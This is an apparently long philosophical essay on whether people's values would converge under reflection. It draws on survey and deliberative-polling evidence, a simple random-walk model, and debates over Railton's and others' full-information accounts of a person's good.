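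Conformity could explain some of the agreement among philosophers. The survey was anonymous by default, so they had little reason to hide unpopular opinions, but many of them first heard of the experience machine from a teacher who thought it refuted hedonism. Students who disagree with most of their teachers may also leave philosophy. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. It seems more likely that believers are drawn to the field than that studying the arguments persuaded them, but the survey can't separate the two explanations. Philosophers can't simply be copying the majority, though, because *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) found that they have quite inaccurate beliefs about how common different views are in their profession. They could still be copying their immediate colleagues.

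Some philosophers answered many of the same questions in both 2009 and 2020, so we can compare their views before and after eleven more years of reflection. The share of this group who chose only consequentialism fell from 29% to 24%, and the share who chose only deontology fell from 23% to 21%. Virtue ethics, the least popular of the three, rose from 16% to 19%. The three camps became closer in size, which is the opposite of what we would expect if philosophers were settling on one theory. Most shifts on other questions were tiny, and Bourget and Chalmers take this to confirm the impression that philosophers seldom change their minds. But these are net figures, so the total would not change if ten people abandoned a theory while ten others adopted it.

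Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. 82% think abortion in the first three months is permissible, and 75% think capital punishment is impermissible. People with rival theories evidently reach the same conclusions on these questions, although the shared politics of university departments may explain this as much as the theories do. Philosophers are almost evenly split on eating meat.

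### Countries moving in the same direction

The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of people in dozens of countries since 1981. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* describes evidence from the survey that national values have become more different. Countries' answers grew further apart on 27 of 40 questions asked in every round. Between each country's first survey and the latest figures, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The widest new gaps were over tolerance of things like homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia. But neighbouring countries became more similar, and the global divergence had slowed by the 2010s.

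In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the same survey for what sounds like the opposite trend. As countries grow richer, their people tend to care less about tradition and survival and more about self-expression. Both findings can be true. On a scale from 0 to 1, Canadians' average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020, while the rating in Hong Kong rose from 0.29 to 0.44, so the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30. The gap will eventually close if opinion in Hong Kong is changing in the same way as in Canada, only more slowly. Twenty years of figures are consistent with that, but also with opinion there settling somewhere else.

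The survey doesn't measure only final goals. Whether divorce can be justified is a moral opinion, and a parent may value obedience only because it keeps a child safe. Still, the answers partly reflect broader priorities. According to *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025), people who care a lot about independence, excitement and pleasure find divorce easier to justify, and people who care about tradition and conformity find it harder.

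Conformity could explain much of the pattern. If people adopt the attitudes of those around them, or give an interviewer the respectable answer, attitudes will become more alike within each region and less alike between regions. People in different regions also haven't all learned the same things. A mother in Lahore and a mother in Melbourne live under different laws and rely on their children to different degrees in old age. The growing difference between their answers is little evidence of what each would want if she knew everything the other knows.

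### A weekend with the same information

Deliberative polls deal with part of this problem by giving everyone the same information. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the survey again.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) analysed the best-known recent example, America in One Room, in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a weekend deliberating in Dallas, while a comparison group of 844 stayed at home and took the same surveys. The researchers picked out 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats had started at opposite extremes. Afterwards, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of them, and on 19 the change was either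 statistically significant or brought both parties to the same side. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The comparison group's views hardly changed.

The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals. So deliberation brought people together mainly where they had been furthest apart. Fishkin and colleagues had expected this because they thought partisans had heard only one side of the argument. If they are right, the weekend corrected errors of awareness. For example, a Democrat who learned what the savings bond would cost could stop supporting it and still care as much about poor children.

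To guard against conformity, the organisers took no show of hands and had participants record their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. But each participant had spent the weekend with the same dozen or so people, and participants' feelings towards the other party had warmed considerably. Some may have adopted opinions partly because they had come to like the people who held them.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same voters again ten months later. They combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but it was back up to 4.01 by the following July. Compared with people who had stayed at home, the deliberators seemed to show no long-term change in their policy opinions. Those who had moved towards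 the middle, from either side, went most of the way back. The weekend did affect how the deliberators voted a year later, apparently by making them more engaged in politics. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that opinions moved back because memories faded and people returned to their usual friends and news. It is also possible that some of the opinions people left Dallas with were never very firm.

### Agreeing about what is at issue

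People can come to understand a disagreement better without resolving it. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this with nine earlier polls on 13 issues, from how Texas should get its electricity to whether Australia should become a republic.

Suppose the options are coal, gas and wind. If everyone sees this as a choice between cheap power and clean power, the options fall on a line with gas in the middle. Some people will rank coal first and others wind, but nobody will rank gas last, because everyone sees it as cheaper than wind and cleaner than coal. List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fitted a single such line. A high share suggests that people agree about what is at issue, even if they want opposite things.

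On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points after deliberation. It rose by 13 points on issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but did not rise on the three that people had already argued about for years. Agreement about the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues, and fell slightly across all of them. On issues where people grew more divided, they also tended to agree more "about what they are disagreeing about", as the researchers put it.

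To test whether people had merely picked up ready-made rankings from politicians, List and colleagues divided them by how much they knew at the end. The share whose rankings fitted one line rose by 15 points among the better informed and by 5 points among the rest, so learning probably contributed to the rise. The small groups did not have to reach a consensus, which makes conformity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

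People mostly ranked policies. In three cases people in Texas ranked goals, such as low costs, a clean environment and a reliable supply, but these are goals for an electricity company, and most people want them as means to health and comfort. The result may still apply to life goals, because something similar has happened to Mara and Tom. After years of argument, neither has changed their mind, but each understands the other's choice better, and they can say exactly where they differ, which is over how much more a person owes to those close by.

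### Agreement that did not come from reasons

People around the world agree about a good deal, and moral attitudes have changed in ways that most of us welcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill think neither fact is strong evidence that humanity will end up with shared values, partly because much agreement is about means such as health and wealth. People who agree can also come to disagree, as the two utilitarians, Ruth and Omar, did once they had a galaxy to fill. And people have practical reasons to conform.

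Their example is polygamy among Mormons. In the nineteenth century it was a defining practice of the church, and the United States government pressed the church hard to give it up. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely. The pressure first changed what Mormons did and eventually changed what they believed, so sincere agreement doesn't prove that people reasoned their way to it.

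Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we judge the past by values we got from the present, so the abolition of slavery, the spread of democracy and the change in attitudes to women were bound to look like progress. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might hold more authoritarian values and be just as pleased with the direction of history. This is a good reason not to infer from these changes that we are approaching the truth. It is a weaker objection to the claim that values converge, because people could all come to want the same thing and be wrong.

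The cause of the change matters more for the question of convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several explanations that have little to do with better reasoning. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise first and win wars, because these values suit modern economies, or because sharing values is convenient for countries that trade with one another. If so, the trend could stop or reverse when circumstances change.

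They also think we overlook moral losses. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Someone who wants as much happiness in the world as possible might even regret small families. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would have more than a billion people, many of them presumably glad to be alive. And some reforms succeeded partly because the people who suffered could protest, strike and argue. Chickens can't do that, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them, so whatever drove past reforms may not work for these questions.

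### The case for expecting more agreement

Much disagreement seems to rest on mistakes that people could correct. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. Others reason badly from principles they share, and would admit the error if someone pointed it out. If most disagreement is like this, people who learn more and reason better should converge, as the parties did in Dallas and as Smith thought people had done in past moral disputes.

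Someone who expects convergence can also explain why philosophers remain divided by suggesting that moral philosophy may be too hard for humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. They think AI systems will probably come to reason about ethics better than any human can, and will find arguments that nobody has thought of. In that case, a survey of today's philosophers shows what people think early in the inquiry, and its even split between three theories doesn't show whether they would eventually agree.

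I think this is the best reason not to give up on convergence, but it is stronger as a reply to pessimists than as an argument for optimism. People have reflected too little for either their disagreement or their agreement to prove much. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that better advice may not bring people together if they start from different values and have different ideas about how to reflect. Each person could use even flawless advice to develop their own outlook.

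### A model of reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. A simple model shows what they are assuming. The numbers below illustrate the idea and are not estimates of how real people change.

We can represent Ruth's and Omar's values as positions on a line, both starting at zero. Whenever they meet a new consideration, each moves one unit left or right with equal probability, independently of the other. At each step the difference between their positions changes by 2, 0 or −2, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the average squared change is ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 2. Because the steps are independent, these averages add up, so after *n* steps the average squared gap is 2*n*. The typical gap is √(2*n*), or about 4.5 after 10 steps and 45 after 1,000. It keeps growing, but more and more slowly, since doubling it takes four times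 as many steps.

Now suppose that something, such as shared needs or a moral truth, pulls both of them back towards zero. We multiply each position by 0.9 before each step to represent this pull. The average squared gap then shrinks to 0.81 of its size before each step adds 2, so it levels off at the value *v* where *v* = 0.81*v* + 2. This makes *v* about 10.5 and the typical gap about 3.2. Ruth and Omar never agree exactly, but they stay close however long they reflect.

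Ruth's temperament might instead pull her towards 10 and Omar's might pull him towards −10. They still start together at zero, but they end up about 20 apart and stay there.

| Typical gap | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 2.0 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Pull towards the same centre | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pull towards centres 20 apart | 4.2 | 13 | 20 |

After two steps, Ruth and Omar will be almost the same distance apart whether they wander freely or are pulled towards the same centre. So if humanity has only just begun to reflect, we can't tell which is happening from the fact that people's values are still fairly close together.

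The model leaves out a lot. People might change less as they run out of new arguments, and then the gap could stop growing even without any pull. If Ruth and Omar read the same books and react to them in the same way, the gap between them will grow more slowly or not at all. Conformity pulls people towards each other rather than towards a fixed point, so two friends who always adjust to one another could stay close for life, whatever values they end up with.

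### Evidence that would tell these cases apart

People who already agree are the least useful to study. If Ruth and Omar start 20 apart and nothing pulls them, the average difference between them stays at 20. A pull towards the same centre reduces it to about 7 after ten steps. Researchers should therefore give people with very different final goals the same information and plenty of time, and see whether their goals become more similar. The Dallas weekend was a short experiment of this kind, but about policies rather than goals.

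To rule out conformity, the researchers would have to keep several groups apart. If the groups still arrived at the same goals, copying between groups could not explain it, although biased briefing materials could. If people agreed within each group but the groups differed, conformity would be the natural explanation. The World Values Survey looks more like this second pattern, with neighbouring countries growing alike and distant regions growing apart, but neighbouring countries also have similar economies and religions, which could explain the pattern too.

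If people had different centres, those moved by an argument would also tend to drift back to their earlier views, as the voters did in the ten months after Dallas. But those voters may have been influenced by their friends and newspapers rather than by anything they deeply cared about. Following people who had been persuaded and had also moved to a new city or left a church would help separate the two explanations. If they returned to their old opinions even when the people around them rejected those opinions, their own values would more likely be the cause.

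Any such study would also need questions that people with different goals would answer differently. Asking whether children's health matters would be useless, since nearly everyone would say yes. A better question would be whether Mara's clinic should save ten children or help fifteen happy children be born, and the study should ask the same people again every few years.

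## Can the wishes of a fully informed self settle what is good for a person?

Suppose researchers ran such a study and found that well-informed people wanted very different lives. Full-information accounts of a person's good could still be true, because they define what is good for each person by what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. On these accounts, if a fully informed Tom would want Tom to stay in his hometown, then staying is good for Tom, whatever a fully informed Mara would want for Mara.

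These accounts are desire theories, which hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, supports the general idea with the case of a man who reads that knowledge is good in itself and dutifully learns a great deal about insects. He doesn't care about what he has learned, never will, and has no use for it. Many people will judge that it hasn't benefited him. Heathwood quotes Peter Railton, who thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage them in any way.

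### From wants to informed wants

On the simplest desire theory, whatever a person actually wants is good for them, but people often want things that do them no good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. People can also fail to want something that would benefit them, like someone who has never wanted to try pineapple but would love it.

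The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested looking instead at what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of what getting it would be like. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) turned this into a procedure, the "cognitive psychotherapy" that Denny and Ernesto seemed to need. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, while the person pictures the available information, nobody may influence them through prestige, praise, blame, rewards or artificial relaxation, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. Brandt counts any desire that survives this process as rational. He proposed that philosophers could then ask what people would rationally desire instead of what is good.

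Sennett objects that some desires are too deeply ingrained for facts to affect. An alcoholic may know that drinking has cost him his family and his job, and still crave a drink. Brandt accepted that such desires are rational by his definition. Sennett would prefer a third category, for desires that information neither strengthens nor removes. Even then, we would not know whether satisfying the craving is good for the man.

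### Railton's adviser

Railton's theory deals better with the alcoholic because it bases his good on what he would want himself to want if he were informed, rather than on what he would crave. His informed self could still feel the craving and wish that he didn't have it.

The version in Railton's 1986 article *Moral realism* starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an improved version, A+. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means. Railton's formula is then:

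Something is good for a person if and only if a fully informed version of that person would want the person to want it, supposing the informed version were going to be in the person's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell this from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though Lonnie finds them unappealing. So clear liquids, rather than milk, are good for Lonnie.

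Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, has to consider what to want for Lonnie rather than for himself, much as Smith's perfectly rational Tom advises the real Tom. If Lonnie's good were whatever Lonnie-Plus wanted for himself, learning could never be good for Lonnie, because Lonnie-Plus already knows everything and so has no wish to learn. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self would love a hard problem to work on over the weekend, but the labourer would get little from one.

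On Railton's theory, people can be wrong about their final goals as well as the means to them. Suppose Tom wants other musicians to admire his playing, and wants this for its own sake. Tom-Plus might see how much this desire spoils Tom's evenings with the quartet and want him to be rid of it. Tom would then have a final goal that is not good for him, a kind of mistake that Hume did not recognise. But on this theory, people make such mistakes only because of something they don't know, haven't fully imagined or have reasoned about badly. If Tom became Tom-Plus and still wanted the real Tom to seek admiration, the theory would not count him as wrong about his own good.

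Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need something cruel or philistine to flourish. Gibbard's Caligula might be one of them. We can still call cruelty morally bad, but Railton thinks it is wishful thinking to claim that it could never be good for the person who enjoys it.

The theory doesn't require different people to converge on the same goals. Railton expects people's interests to be alike only as far as they and their circumstances are alike. But he notes that people who want different careers or styles of life usually also have different beliefs, and that people's desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do. This is only weak evidence for convergence, because people who already want the same things also tend to read the same books and believe the same people.

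We can sometimes find out what an informed self would want by trying things. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and feels better, while Lonnie remains listless. If Lonnie ever tries them, he may feel better too and come to want them next time, without knowing why. This is a good way to learn about drinks but is less useful for life goals, since Tom can't spend twenty years at the malaria clinic and then be forty again.

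### Wants that are not about oneself

Mara's informed self might want her to go to the clinic because her work there would save children, even if it would ruin her health. By Railton's formula, going would then be good for Mara, but it seems more natural to say that she would be sacrificing her own good for the children's.

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether we would prefer an important boost to our career or the preservation of 10,000 acres of rain forest. Someone can prefer to save the forest without thinking it would benefit her more than the career boost. If every informed preference counted towards a person's good, nobody could knowingly sacrifice their own good for anything. Most full-information theorists therefore exclude some preferences, but Sobel finds no convincing account of which ones to exclude.

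Heathwood points out that counting only desires about one's own life would exclude a fan's desire for her team to win, though the win does seem to benefit her. We could instead ask what Mara-Plus would want for Mara's sake. That gives the right answer, but only because we already have some idea of what it is to benefit Mara, which the theory was supposed to explain.

### Living every life

Tom-Plus has to know what Tom's possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because nobody could know this in the way the theory requires. Descriptions are not enough, because some experiences can't be conveyed to people who have had nothing like them, so Tom-Plus would have to experience the lives himself.

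A person could live different possible lives one after another and remember each one, but the memories would change how he experienced the later lives. In Sobel's example, someone who has kissed many times can't experience another kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, a life of settled faith in a remote village would feel different to someone who remembered being a sceptical lawyer in Paris.

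Sobel then considers giving the informed self amnesia before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. This self would live each life without remembering the others, but someone would still have to compare them. The villager might rank a life of prayer far above a career in law, while the lawyer might rank them the opposite way. The person who remembers both lives is not much like the villager or the lawyer, and it's unclear why we should trust his ranking more than theirs.

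Don Loeb, another critic, argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed would take many lifetimes. Brandt had avoided this problem by requiring only the information available in the person's own day, but then what is good for someone depends on what science has discovered by then. On his view, fresh fruit would not be good for a medieval sailor if nobody yet knew that it prevents scurvy.

The best reply is that the comparison doesn't have to be perfect. People do compare experiences they can't have again. A woman of sixty can remember her first kiss and know that she wouldn't exchange her marriage for it. Railton also allows ties, in which the informed self finds several lives equally appealing and all are equally good. And he suggests that we could work up to full information gradually. We know that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his desire for milk if he learned what milk would do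 to him, and a long series of small changes like this might lead to Lonnie-Plus. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

Sobel's argument therefore does little to weaken the claim that clear liquids are good for Lonnie. It is a much stronger objection when the possible lives would turn Tom into very different people, as lives built around different goals often would. A defender can reply that neither life is then better for him. That may be true, but it would mean the theory gives no guidance on some of the largest choices people make.

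### Different pictures of the same facts

Even if Tom-Plus could hold all the facts in mind, his wishes could depend on how he pictured them. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that different ways of representing the same facts can make a person want different things. Tom could learn about the clinic from a table of survival rates, a film of the ward on a bad night, or a letter from a child's mother, and all three could be accurate. Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" presentation, but the film and the letter are both vivid, and one might make Tom want to go while the other makes him want to stay.

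Tom-Plus could study every version as often as he liked. If his wish stayed the same throughout, we wouldn't have to choose between them. If it changed, Sobel's 2009 article suggests a way to choose. He thinks the information is meant to show what an option would really be like, so the film would be better than the table because it is closer to what Tom would experience on a night shift. But this doesn't help with facts that Tom would never experience, such as how a child's life goes after she leaves the clinic. Those facts may be the best reason for going, and no way of picturing them is obviously right.

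### A stranger's advice

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people may have no reason to care what their informed selves want. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes her friends feel, her informed self must be able to empathise with them, and will probably want her to be gentler. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what that self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

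Rosati also doubted that the adviser could have a single point of view. When we choose between liquorice and peach ice cream, our tastes stay the same whichever we eat. But someone choosing between becoming attentive to other people's feelings and staying stubbornly blind to them also chooses which sensibilities to develop and which to lose. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that nothing in its own character could make it prefer one of them.

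Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible. He adds that her objections apply only to theories that require *full* information, not to those that require as much as the person can take in. This more modest theory is easier to believe, but it leaves out some mistakes. If the blunt woman can't take in what her friends feel, her informed self won't know it either, and we can no longer say that she is missing something.

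The worry about authority has a better answer, which is that people do not usually treat what they would want with more experience as alien. Sobel notes that we ask locals which restaurants are good, and that parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. Suppose we learned that, if we knew all about something, we would want ourselves not to want it. Railton thinks we would normally count this against it. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led us to seek it.

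These answers work best when the person already wants to know better, and less well when the advice is about what sort of person to be. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify people with the motives they now have, while people may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that these ideals are part of what motivates people. If the blunt woman would like to be a good friend, she has a reason to listen to her sensitive adviser, even if she can't yet feel what the adviser feels. Beaulieu's reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

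Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. He may be right, but desire theorists can't easily agree. If a person can benefit from something that could never matter to them, the man who studied insects may have benefited from it after all. Rosati later concluded that there are "pretty conclusive reasons to reject" desire theories of welfare.

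Sobel suggested in 1994 that an informed self who had known every kind of life might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and think it not worth living. Tom-Plus, for example, who remembers being a great composer, might see nothing worth wanting in an amateur quartet.

We can't prevent this by requiring Tom-Plus to be benevolent because, as Shemmer points out, benevolence means wanting to promote Tom's good, which is what we are trying to define. Railton can say that Tom-Plus must suppose he will become Tom, with Tom's tastes and abilities. Tom-Plus would then have a selfish reason to want Tom's evenings to be enjoyable. But people can dread a future in which they would be content. Heathwood cites Thomas Nagel's case of an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him as happy as a well-fed infant. Many people would rather die than become that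 man, though he doesn't mind his condition. If Tom-Plus felt that way about becoming Tom, Railton's formula would count Tom's happy life as bad for him, which is hard to accept.

### Advice that nobody could justify

Shemmer's own objection is that Tom-Plus needs some standard for turning his own preferences into wishes for Tom. Tom-Plus can't appeal to benevolence, so Shemmer proposes that Tom-Plus should want Tom to have only those desires that he could justify to Tom, or at least to someone Tom has good reason to trust. Otherwise his advice would be an imposition.

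Advice about means easily meets this standard. For instance, Williams's man could have the petrol in his glass tested. But Shemmer also imagines going to the latest James Bond film because he is in the mood for a good action film. He has a terrible time, because watching it makes him want something subtler, and he would have been better off at a drama. Yet no information he could have had beforehand would have justified a change of plan, since the film was the good action film he wanted. By Shemmer's standard, his informed self could not reasonably have wanted him to want the drama, so Railton's theory can't explain why the drama would have been better for him.

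Railton's defenders should reject the standard, because his formula defines what is good for people, and people can't always find that out in time, as the Bond film shows. The defenders would still need something to guide the adviser's wishes, and enjoyment is the obvious candidate. Shemmer thinks appealing to enjoyment would be circular, because desire theorists also hope to explain what pleasure is. But it is circular only if enjoying something means the same as benefiting from it. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues that people have basic standing desires for certain feelings. If so, the drama would have been a means to something Shemmer's filmgoer already wanted.

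Enjoyment helps less with Shemmer's hardest case. A man's hatred of gay people is among his deepest attitudes. His informed self has spent two weeks stranded on an island with a gay man, now respects gay people, and thinks the actual man's prejudices are holding back his happiness. The actual man can only conclude that his informed self has gone mad. Most of us would side with the informed self, but perhaps because we think hatred is bad rather than because we have worked out what this man would want.

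Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how Railton's theory could explain why anything is good for a person in itself. A traveller feels miserable in his apartment and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival nearby. Zhuang considers how we could tell whether his informed self would want him to go. If only the informed self could know, Zhuang thinks the theory rests on a personal preference that it leaves unexplained. If we can tell because the traveller already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, although Railton wanted it to be independent of what people think. And if we can tell only because he would come to love music with full information, that doesn't give him a reason to go if he feels nothing for music now.

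Railton has answers to most of this. He calls a fact independent if it holds whether or not anyone believes it. A man's love of music can be such a fact, just as Lonnie's dehydration is, even if nobody else can tell. The man who feels nothing for music is a more serious problem, but his case is a new form of Rosati's worry about authority. It's plausible that going to the festival would be good for him if he would love it within ten minutes of arriving, but if he would first need ten years of training, it's much less plausible that his informed self's enthusiasm bears on what is good for him.

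### Why improve desires that create value?

Each of these replies tries to make the informed self more believable or more relevant. David Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) asks why desire theorists should want an informed self at all. As Sobel reports the argument, it compares using an informed self to improving a watch. I have good reason to put a new battery in my watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if my watch made it noon by showing noon, a new battery could not make it more accurate.

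Desire theorists believe that wanting something is what makes it good for a person. Enoch asks what better information could then improve. Desire theorists can answer that informed desires fit our judgments about what benefits people, but then they seem to be adjusting the theory to produce answers they already accept. They can also answer that we ordinarily trust informed desires more than ignorant ones. Enoch replies that we do so because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value for those desires to track. He allows that theorists who openly propose to revise our ideas about value are in a stronger position, and Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and others openly proposed such revisions.

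Sobel himself replies that an uninformed desire is not really for its object. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, and that marriage isn't available. Information does help her track independent facts, but these are about what the marriage would be like, not about its value. Sobel compares this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that the first one doesn't taste of toothpaste. They can do this without knowing which flavour the taster will prefer, or thinking that the taster ought to prefer one.

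This seems a good answer to Enoch, though he disputed it in his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But it also makes Sobel's 1994 objection more pressing. If information matters only because it lets people forecast each option accurately, the theory loses its rationale wherever such a forecast is impossible, as Sobel admits. He still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available. His answer also supports less idealisation than Railton wanted. Either of two weaker requirements might be enough to stop the wedding: Williams's, that people have no false beliefs, or the philosopher David Lewis's, that they imagine their options accurately.

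Railton could answer Enoch differently. In *Moral realism* he holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts such as his dehydration and what his stomach can digest. These facts would also give rise to Lonnie-Plus's wish, but the wish doesn't make the liquids good for Lonnie. Railton compares the wish to a perfectly informed observer's confidence that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The observer's confidence matches the probability, but the laws of physics determine that probability. On this view the informed wish tracks what is good for Lonnie, so improving it makes sense. Enoch could still ask why these facts about Lonnie, rather than others, make something good for him. If the only answer is that they would produce the wish, then the wish makes it good for him after all.

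### Counting the desires people actually have

Some desire theorists avoid Enoch's question by giving up idealisation. Mark Murphy argued in 1999 that this was the best response to the objections to informed selves, and that philosophers had never had an adequate reason to introduce such selves. Eden Lin has since defended the same conclusion.

Heathwood explains how this could work by distinguishing what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. Suppose he very much wants to eat something, not knowing that he is allergic to it. It seems absurd to say that eating it would be good for him. Satisfying the desire is good in itself, but it also makes him ill, which frustrates his desires to be free of pain and to play golf. Eating the food is therefore bad for him all things considered, and his actual desires are enough to explain why. Similarly, the woman who marries her sweetheart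 gets something she wants, but then for years gets very little else that she wants.

This theory avoids the problem of an adviser's authority, because it doesn't rely on an adviser. Heathwood notes that what we would want under ideal conditions might bore or even disgust us as we are, whereas our actual desires can't be alien to us in that way. But the theory has trouble with desires that disappoint us when they are satisfied, as when Arpaly's David became rich. Hubin would take David's disappointment as a sign that he had never wanted wealth for its own sake. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that some desires are for several things together. On that view, if David wanted both to be rich and to enjoy it, becoming rich satisfied only part of his desire.

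On this view, people can be mistaken in fewer ways than on Railton's. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues that if disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, your moral attitudes could never be mistaken and you would have no reason to reflect on them. This objection only partly applies here, because people can still misread what they want, as Leon may, or overlook its downsides. But they can't be mistaken in wanting something for its own sake, however little they know about it. So if Tom's wish for admiration is as strong as his wish to be with his children, it is in itself as good a guide to his interests.

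Giving up the informed self also doesn't settle which of a person's desires should count when they change. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then dreading it as the day approaches. Most people would go by the dread. But if he will regret not jumping for years, perhaps he should force himself. An informed adviser would at least know about the regret in advance. Even so, Tom-Plus might know exactly how Tom will feel about having stayed at home, whether at fifty, when his children leave, or at eighty, and still not know which of those feelings should guide his advice.

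## Does reflection discover a person's goals or partly create them?

There may also be more than one fully informed version of Tom. Suppose Tom could learn everything that bears on how he should live, starting either with a year at the malaria clinic or with a year at home with his children. Both versions of him would know the same things in the end, but one might want to go and the other to stay. Unless we have a reason to trust one version more, we can't say that reflection uncovered what Tom cared about all along, since the order in which he learned things would have helped to make him care about it.

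### Choosing how to reflect

Carlsmith's 2021 essay, which includes the cases of Denny and Ernesto, is mainly about this problem. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because a suitably idealised version of them would favour it. On this view, idealised people don't detect value that was already there, so Enoch asked what idealisation could improve. Carlsmith asks which idealisation we should use.

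The answer would be easy for some agents, such as a robot he imagines whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in one particular place in its code. However much the robot learned, we could check that its goal was still the same by reading that code. People's goals aren't stored in one place like this. Tom's desires, beliefs, habits and fears are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into a clear set of goals. We can't require idealisation to leave his goals unchanged, because on this view his goals are whatever he has at the end of it.

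Some ways of changing a person, such as a blow to the head, plainly don't count as idealisation, but others are hard to classify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He might now call this brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. If his ideal self has to have read everything, it may well be an egoist.

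Carlsmith considers three things that could determine the right idealisation procedure: the world, the person's present attitudes, and the attitudes the person would have after idealisation.

If the world determines it, the best candidate is full information, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. No human brain could hold that much, so Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain why this is good, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. The actual Joe would rather fill the world with happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but the altruist would also agree with the novel if he read it, so Joe's agreement wouldn't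 show whether galaxy Joe had seen something precious or had turned into an alien who remembers being Joe.

Full information would also leave many of Tom's conflicts unresolved. If he can't work out from everything he knows now how much his music should count against his children, it is hard to see how more facts would help. Philosophers therefore add requirements, such as a vivid imagination, a calm mood or coherent principles. But whoever designs the procedure has to rely on their own values to judge that a calm mood is better than a passionate one, or to decide how many firm convictions to give up for a simpler principle. Scientists may prefer simple theories because these are more often true, but that is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about values. A moral realist can avoid relying on their own values by choosing the procedure most likely to lead to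 the truth, but that option isn't open to someone who thinks idealisation is what makes things valuable.

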